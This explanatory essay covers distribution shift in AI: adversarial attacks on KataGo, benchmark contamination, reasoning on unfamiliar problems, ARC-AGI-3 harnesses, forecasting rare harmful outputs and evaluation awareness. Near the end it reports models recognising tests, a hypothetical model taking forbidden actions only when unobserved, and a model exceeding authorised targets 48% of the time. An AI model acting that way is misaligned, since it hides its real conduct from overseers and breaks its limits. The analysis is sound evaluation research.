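Researchers froze the Go program KataGo so that it could no longer learn, and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that was rewarded for beating it. When the opponent planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength the researchers judged superhuman. Human amateurs easily beat the trained opponent.

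In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and trains on the games, so its developers could always generate more data rather than rely on a fixed dataset. But self-play also has a training distribution, which is the positions that arise in those games. Neither copy had learned to exploit a ring, so the misjudgement seldom led to a loss and training did little to correct it. More games of the same kind would have contained few additional examples of such losses.

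The case also shows a limit of DAgger's approach. Collecting data in the states a policy reaches by itself protects it against its own mistakes, but an opponent can lead it to states it would otherwise almost never reach. This is a covariate shift, because the frequency of positions changed while the rules of Go and the right move in each position stayed the same. The opponent chose the new frequencies to do the most harm.

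KataGo's developers later added examples of such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One repeatedly alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained opponents won 91% of games against the network trained on ring positions, 81% against the one trained on repeated attacks and 78% against the transformer. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle, which a human player can grasp from a few games.

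### Random levels and adversarial search

Tests on random new levels measure average performance over the levels the generator produces. CoinRun's generator puts every coin at the right-hand end, so the agent that ignores coins would do as well on ten million new levels as on the first thousand. Langosco's group exposed the problem by changing the generator, but they first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

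Adversarial search requires less guessing about where a system is weak, because the search finds the weakness. It is also far better at finding rare failures. Suppose a fatal ring arises in one game in 100,000 against ordinary opponents. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 such games to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The trained opponent produced a ring in nearly every game.

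KataGo still almost never loses to ordinary players, and the adversary's 97% win rate does not estimate how often it would. Weighting the results, as in the driving simulations, can't correct for this because nobody can estimate how often an opponent designed to beat KataGo would appear. Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on whether someone is choosing situations to make the system fail. The owner of a kitchen robot needs to know its average performance over ordinary kitchens, because nobody moves the salad dressing to make the robot fail. A Go program that plays strangers for money needs to withstand the hardest opponent among them. Once one player publishes a winning trick, others can use it, so the program's average performance changes too.

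When a search for weaknesses finds none, the system may have none, or the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place. The defended versions of KataGo would have looked much safer if researchers had tested them only against the old attackers, because a fixed set of attacks has the same limits as any other fixed test. Tseng and colleagues found the remaining weakness by training new attackers against each defence.

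Testers also have to decide which situations are fair, because a search for failures could make any robot fail by switching off the lights. The rules settle this in Go, but people have to judge what is fair for robot arms. The "LIBERO-Pro2.0" researchers reviewed more than 82 hours of simulated runs and corrected or removed changes that had made a task impossible.

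## Language models on unfamiliar problems

The researchers who rearranged LIBERO's tabletops knew which tasks the robot models had trained on. Nobody outside the company that built a leading language model has a full list of what it trained on. The training text includes much of the public web, and developers disclose little about the rest. When a model solves a logic puzzle, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it worked out the answer or had trained on the same puzzle with different names.

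To get around this, researchers have trained small models on data they control, altered well-known problems, and written new ones. They have also tried to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a test.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its problems or answers are in the training data. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of some kind, and 20% of the test problems were in its training data. If it remembers the answers to all of those, it scores

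0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 50% = 60%.

A larger test with the same share of leaked problems would inflate the score by the same ten points, because the inflation is not sampling error.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

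Overly strict tests and solutions leaked into the training data make each other worse. If a test accepts only a fix written in one particular way, it rejects other correct fixes and so favors a model that has memorized the original. Exact copies of the problems are fairly easy to delete from the training data, but reworded versions and forum posts that discuss the solution are much harder to find.

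### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided contamination by training models from scratch on data the researchers generated. They studied chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The models had to transform short strings of letters. One operation, here called R, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, M, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row.

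The models got 100% of problems exactly right on combinations from the training data. After training on RR, RM and MR, they got 0.01% right on MM. The intermediate string was always correct, but the final answer was almost always wrong, apparently because the models finished with a familiar second step. Models trained only on RM and tested on MR always wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

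Small changes in length or format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make them four letters long. The researchers also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (numerical weights) and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Corrupting 5% of the input reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

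Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also proved a bound,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · D + sampling error,

where B is the largest possible loss and D measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. But if the two don't overlap at all, the bound is at least 2B and rules nothing out, as with the camera in snow. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

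In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models. He adds that real reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course, whereas these puzzles only require a fixed procedure. The results for Llama and Qwen partly address the objection about size, since Qwen also scored 0.01% on new combinations, but they don't address the objection about the puzzles.

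The models could also fit the training data without learning the operations separately. Two operations make only four two-step combinations, and the models had trained on three of them. Memorising those three combinations worked as well on that data as learning the two operations and how to join them. Similarly, in CoinRun, running to the right worked as well as going for the coin until the coin was moved. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned it.

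### Combining familiar steps

A similar experiment with more variety had a very different result. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to transform strings of symbols using five operations, such as reversing and duplicating. Five operations make 125 possible three-step problems, so memorising complete sequences of operations is less practical. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations.

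| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems, steps written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step problems, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| One-step problems, steps written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |

The model could also use an operation in multi-step problems after training on it only in isolation. When the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, accuracy on nine-step problems was still 67 to 87%, depending on the operation.

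If every step of a long problem is familiar, the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. Liang and colleagues proved a version of this for language models. In their experiment, however, the steps seem to have become less familiar as the problems got longer. The model solved 99.3% of three-step problems, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. At that rate, it would have solved 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 79.3%, which implies an error rate of 2.5% per step. Longer problems have longer lists of remaining operations, and the model had never trained on lists that long.

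Without a full written record of the current string and remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. This record and the greater variety of combinations probably explain why Liang's models succeeded where Zhao's failed, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, can also help. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models that only copied worked solutions reached 4.8% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of operations. Adding reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and on combined operations to 42.6%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised combining three or four numbers to reach a target, a puzzle called Countdown. A small model could then solve nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40%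 with six, given 32 attempts at each.

Whether a problem is out-of-distribution depends on how one divides it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) applies this idea to software that splits a task and passes the parts to a language model. The task as a whole can be new while each part resembles something in the training data.

### Altered versions of known problems

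Researchers can test a commercial model, which they can't retrain from scratch, by changing a problem it probably knows and measuring how much its accuracy falls. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whatever the number, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when the shift was 13, but produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it" when the shift was two.

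GPT-4 also made errors with the common cipher when the hidden sentence was unlikely, such as changing the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". This is covariate shift, because the right answer follows from the same rule but the inputs are rarer. In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. o1 did much better on rare ciphers but was still less accurate when the answer was an improbable sentence.

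*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested are now old, so their scores are no guide to how current models would perform. The method is still useful as a check for contamination, provided the altered questions are no harder than the originals. Larger numbers, for example, make the arithmetic harder whether or not the model remembers the question.

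A 2025 dispute showed how hard such changes can be to interpret. For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves.

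*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the failures to the length of the answers. Models sometimes cut a solution short, saying this was to keep it from getting too long, yet they could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Critics also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple researchers replied that the models were well within their length limits and that the first wrong move came at around move 40 for eight disks and within about the first 100 moves for ten. A later test, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), gave models up to 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) for puzzles with up to eight disks. No answer reached that limit, so lack of space was not the main problem there.

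Neither side needs to be entirely right. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, however many disks there are, its chance of a perfect solution is

0.99^127 ≈ 28% for seven disks, 0.99^255 ≈ 8% for eight and 0.99^1023 ≈ 0.003% for ten.

The model's ability is the same throughout, although the result looks like a collapse. Its first mistake would come after 100 moves on average, roughly what the Apple researchers found for ten disks. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so it is a better test of reliability over many steps than of performance on unfamiliar problems.

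### ARC-AGI and the problem of familiar formats

Newly written test problems avoid the risk that a model has seen copies in its training data, but they may still resemble older problems. In 2019, François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. The organisers keep the official test puzzles private. A harder second version followed in March 2025.

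The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can prepare for a benchmark's private puzzles without seeing them. A model generates many puzzles of the same type and tries to solve them. Software checks the solutions, and the model trains on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, most of the private ones are likely to resemble something in the training data.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC assigns these colours to these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that data contributed to its score.

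ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and how to win. Only 25 games are public, and the private ones mostly use different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, the developers tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

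If a typical human player needs h moves to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many moves as the human, would score

(1/15) × (1/5)² ≈ 0.27%.

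A model can therefore score below 1% despite some success on easy levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best score was 0.37% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation had adopted a baseline closer to the median player, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led its revised table with 0.50%.

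Scores then rose quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on another version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the harness contributes

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each new position and determines what it keeps from earlier turns. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

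Memory seems to explain most of the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

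OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with those settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, yet OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same games. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. If Sol had mostly trained with its earlier reasoning available, the harness was a distribution shift, and part of the low score came from having to work in an unfamiliar way rather than from unfamiliar games.

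Chollet responded that general settings any customer can use are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. An early experiment supports his concern about such harnesses. Researchers built one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game Opus scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games and not others.

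### How new the games were

The individual private games were new to Astra, unless some had leaked, but the type of task was not. Developers had known the format since at least March and could have generated practice games, just as they could generate grid puzzles.

A separate test suggests that such practice may matter. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Two rival models scored about the same, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

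Even if Astra practised on similar games, its result is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind, but weaker evidence about tasks with an unfamiliar format. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, apparently in the adapter. To do that on a private game, a model has to work out the rules quickly, because it can't replay a memorised solution. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote the rules down as compact logical statements.

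The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months also shows that language models can learn to do at least some of these tasks, despite their low scores at launch. The improvement could come from better general reasoning, better preparation for the tasks, or both, and developers are unlikely to publish the training data needed to tell which.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems guard better against contamination, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some set of closed loops covers every link exactly twice. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions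 with known answers.

Mathematicians have published a great many techniques, and a model may find a new proof by combining them in a way nobody had tried. Many human proofs come about the same way, so this doesn't make the achievement less real. But it means an unsolved problem can be closer to the training data than a simple game. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model credited with the conjecture, scored 7.8% on games that Alberto says people reliably solve with scores above 90%.

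Mathematics also has an advantage over most tasks because experts or software can check a proof. A developer can let a model fail 999 times and keep the one attempt that works. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. A doctor who asks a model about one patient has no such check and needs the first answer to be right. Readers also can't tell from a list of solved problems how often a model fails unless the developer publishes the failures too.

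### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Even if tests and real use have the same distribution, a test may be too small to reveal rare failures. A developer might try 1,000 dangerous requests before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale from a test in which none had occurred.

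Their method relies on a model's answers to the same request varying. A model asked how to make a poison may refuse nearly every time but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. It gives more information than a single answer, because two requests that the model refused may have very different chances of producing a harmful answer.

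First, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p of every request in the test. Sampling millions of answers to each would cost too much, so in most experiments they chose a specific harmful answer and computed the probability that the model would produce it. Next, they take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of requests. The justification comes from extreme value theory, as in the estimates of market losses. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that

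−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 as n increases tenfold from 100 to 1,000, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase.

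| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A test with 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers. Among 100,000 requests, the developer should expect at least one that gets a harmful answer about one in every ten times it is sent.

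Many weak requests can also add up. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 requests that each have a chance of 1 in 100,000, this is about 63%, although no single request is likely to succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with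 72% for the simpler method.

The method's predictions of how many requests would exceed a chosen probability were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. In a more realistic test, the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by sampling real answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any request would work more than half the time.

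Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast considerably. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require making a billion requests. They also assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the test, but someone trying to get harmful answers will change tactics after each refusal, as the opponents trained against KataGo did.

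### When a model recognises a test

Testing can itself cause another shift. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave differently in each, in which case the results apply only to its behaviour in tests. Gemini's use of ARC's colours shows that a model can recognise a benchmark from its format alone. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

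A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%, ten times too low, and running more tests of the same kind will give the same wrong figure. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would not correct this error, because they start from elicitation probabilities measured in tests.

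Good test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Astra's score could mean that it had learned to respect limits or that it recognised the situation as a test.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using real requests. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or from a small trial release. This is fairly easy for single questions, which a developer can put to the new model. For an agent that works on a computer for hours, the developer also has to simulate the files, websites and people it deals with, and mistakes in the simulation can show the agent that it is being tested.

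## Whether past data can prepare a system for the unforeseen

To forecast a language model's rare failures, Jones and colleagues had to assume that future requests would come from the same distribution as their test requests. This kind of forecast is impossible for situations that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as a driverless car's first encounter with a newly invented vehicle. Researchers disagree about whether more data could prepare a system for these situations or it needs some other way to cope.

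### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she can work out the odds. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines Knightian uncertainty as a lack of any quantifiable knowledge about a possible occurrence. Someone in the Stone Age would have faced this uncertainty about when people would build a computer, because they had no concept of a computer and no way to work out the odds.

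Milton Friedman thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid, because economists can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) reply in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that many events are not conceivable in advance. They quote John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that anyone able to state the probability of inventing the wheel would already have invented it.

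Friedman's view covers more cases than this reply suggests, because we can estimate the chance that something unlisted will happen without knowing what it will be. The Good-Turing estimate, for example, gives the chance that the next mention in a text concerns a fact absent from the data. But it works only while the mentions keep coming from the same distribution. Knightian uncertainty is harder to handle because the process that produces events changes in ways nobody can describe beforehand.

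### The argument from evolution

Lehman and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward, so it assigns no probability to a state outside the set. Researchers usually assume that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in.

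Most methods also discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay. For a robot that makes five decisions a second, a disaster 1,000 steps away is 200 seconds away, and it counts for

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

of what it would count now. Training therefore gives the robot almost no reason to avoid it.

Their next premise is that the usual extensions still train agents for a closed world, where the range of situations is fixed in advance. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, but researchers choose the distribution of tasks. The agent's best strategy is then to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution learned in training. It can do this perfectly and still be unable to learn anything its designers did not anticipate.

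Optimising a system heavily can make it more fragile. An aircraft that carries exactly enough fuel for its route is cheapest to run on every ordinary flight, because spare fuel is useful only when something unexpected happens. If the training environment contains no surprises, an optimiser will remove the spare fuel.

The last premise is that evolution produced robust creatures without any of these assumptions. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four features of evolution: it keeps producing different ways of living, it discards those that fail over any length of time, each species creates new problems for the others, and any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

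They conclude that machine learning has a blind spot, which developers might fix by keeping many different solutions and discarding those that fail on later surprises. This is a more modest claim than saying machines can't cope with the unforeseen. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that optimisation needs to be accompanied by an open-ended search for novelty.

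The premises about the mathematics are mostly sound, but the assumptions behind a training method do not limit what the trained system can do. The theory behind image classifiers assumes no distribution shift, yet CLIP handles quite a lot of it. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that large models work well in many open-ended settings and suggest that very broad data let the models interpolate between familiar cases at an abstract level.

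### Extinctions and lucky survivors

Evolution looks less impressive if we also count its failures. By the usual estimate, more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Trilobites lasted over 200 million years and then died out. Lehman and colleagues say that life as a whole would probably survive a full-scale nuclear war, which is plausible, but any particular species could still die out.

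Survivors can also look robust when they were only lucky. Suppose 1,000 lineages each have a 50% chance of surviving a shock. After ten shocks, about one lineage remains (1,000 / 2¹⁰). It has survived all ten, but its chance of surviving the next is still 50%.

The filter does work if some lineages are better at surviving shocks in general. Suppose half of the 1,000 lineages instead have an 80% chance of surviving each shock. After ten shocks, about 54 of these remain, compared with an average of only 0.5 of the others. The argument from evolution therefore depends on whether traits that help a creature survive one kind of shock also help with other kinds. Some traits seem to do this. For example, a mouse's fear of open spaces can protect it from a predator that its ancestors never met.

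The zebra mussels are weaker evidence, because nobody noticed the organisms that died on the way, and because the Great Lakes, like much of the mussels' European range, are fresh water in a temperate climate.

Evolution has also had more than three billion years, and it can continue when individuals die. A carmaker can't put thousands of different driving programs on the road and let most of them crash. It could do so in a simulator, but someone would have to program the unexpected events. In practice, the cars in a fleet run largely the same program. Lehman and colleagues warn that hundreds of cars could fail on the same day in the same rare weather, much as Waymo's cars stalled together in the San Francisco power cut.

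One could test their proposal by giving a diverse population of agents and a single conventionally trained agent the same computing power, then exposing both to changes chosen by people who had no part in the training. If the population did no better, that would count against the proposal. They know of no work that has used open-ended search to address the problem directly.

### Arguments from the limits of sampling

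Hector Levesque makes a statistical argument in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He imagines estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. Most are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion each. After a million draws, the average seems to be about 1,000. Then a draw of 10 billion raises the estimate to 10,000, where it stays until the sample reaches a billion. The next draw is one of the numbers near 100 trillion, and the estimate rises to about 100,000.

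This sequence would not be unusual. Only one number in a billion is a giant, so a sample of a billion has a 37% chance of containing none, even though the giants account for most of the average. If each number were the yearly deaths from a new technology meant to prevent the roughly 36,000 US traffic deaths a year, the technology would look safer than traffic in a sample with no giants, when it was in fact more dangerous.

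Levesque calls this collection long-tailed, but the difficulty comes from its heavy tail. His example shows that sampling alone can give false confidence for a very long time, but it assumes that sampling is the only source of information. An engineer who knows how a technology works may be able to rule out 100 trillion deaths without any sample.

Levesque's remedy is common sense, background knowledge that a system can use to work out what to do in unfamiliar circumstances. The example doesn't show that common sense would be enough, because it wouldn't reveal the hidden giants either. There would be less reason to build in such knowledge separately if a system trained only on examples handled rare situations about as well as common ones, in a test large enough to include both.

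In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly that minds, languages and societies are complex systems whose elements and rules keep changing, so no sample of their past behaviour represents their future behaviour. They conclude that no mathematical model can reproduce these systems adequately, including neural networks, which are mathematical models fitted to samples.

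If a system's rules change without any stable pattern, the conclusion about samples follows. The conclusion about models also requires that a model be nearly complete to be adequate, which weather forecasting gives reason to doubt. The atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can forecast it in detail a month ahead, but a five-day forecast is still useful. Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines would not master human language. Current language models converse fluently, which is evidence against that conclusion unless mastery means something that a conversation can't reveal.

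Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue from the cost of reducing errors. They use a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power N grows:

error ≈ (N / N_c)^(−α),

where N_c is a constant. For random sampling in scientific simulations, α is 1/2, so a tenfold reduction in error takes 10² = 100 times the resources. For language models they take α = 0.1, which they consider generous given OpenAI's measurements from 2020. The same reduction then takes

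10^(1/0.1) = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion times the resources.

They suggest that α is so small because of how the networks learn. A network that turned every bell-shaped input distribution into a bell-shaped output distribution could learn very little, so learning requires outputs with other shapes. In complex systems, distributions with these other shapes often have heavy tails, and estimating the average of a heavy-tailed distribution takes far more data.

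The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is speculative. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that a distribution can differ from a bell curve without having a heavy tail. In their own example, the outputs tend to pile up at −1 and 1 and never go beyond them, so the distribution has no long tails. They also concede that the loss in the scaling law, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is not the same as the model's rate of wrong answers.

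The scaling law also describes performance on text similar to the training data, so it is little guide to unforeseen situations. At most, the argument shows that making language models larger is a very inefficient way to make them reliable. Coveney and Succi do not analyse reasoning models in detail, though they doubt that systems built from language models will avoid the problem. Their pessimism would be wrong if error rates on scientific work fell tenfold with far less than ten billion times the computing power. They wrote that GPT-4.5 had brought no substantial progress in mathematics and science, but GPT-6 Astra's 98% on research-level mathematics questions suggests that developers have found more efficient ways to improve models than increasing size alone.

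### Familiar parts in new combinations

Past data may help prepare a system for an unforeseen situation because such situations usually consist of familiar parts. Few drivers have trained for a sofa in the fast lane, for example, but they know about sofas, lanes and collisions. With 100 kinds of object, 100 places and 100 things that can happen, a million combinations are possible, but a system that can learn the parts separately and combine them may need to learn only 300 things.

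In Liang and colleagues' string puzzles, a model trained on three-step problems solved most nine-step ones, which gives some support for this. Broader data also supply more parts. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes how a large model trained on nearly everything available can represent almost everything its designers know about. A Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel, might still be new to the model, but the model would probably have the features to tell the board apart from known objects.

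Progress in self-driving cars also gives the optimists some support. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) cites insufficient progress in robotics and self-driving cars as evidence that the world changes too unexpectedly for statistical reasoning to be the core of AI. Waymo's driverless service is now large enough to weaken that evidence. However, Waymo's engineers keep changing the software and restrict where the cars may go, so the service doesn't show that a fixed system can cope by itself.

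The argument assumes that parts behave the same way in combination as they do separately. Lehman and colleagues give a counterexample. An unfamiliar mushroom may have the cap size of one edible species and the thickness of another, and a classifier that interpolates between them will classify it as safe. The mushroom may be deadly, so a sensible person leaves it alone. A system can combine familiar parts to work out what a new situation resembles, but here the resemblance is misleading.

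If scores on familiar kinds of task kept rising as training data grew, but scores on truly new combinations stayed flat, that would be evidence against the optimists' view that past data can prepare a system for the unforeseen. Opus 5's results on Ning's puzzle games hint at such a gap, but they come from one small private benchmark.

### Learning during the task

A system that can learn during use may not need to be prepared for everything. Language models can pick up a rule from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of new ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them. Lehman and colleagues cited an earlier set of ARC puzzles as tasks that language models had struggled with until recently, so that weakness has shrunk since.

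The objection could still apply to meta-learning if Astra had practised on similar games. To tell the effect of practice from a more general ability, researchers would have to test models on a format that appeared after training ended. Results from the first weeks of a new benchmark are therefore more informative than later ones.

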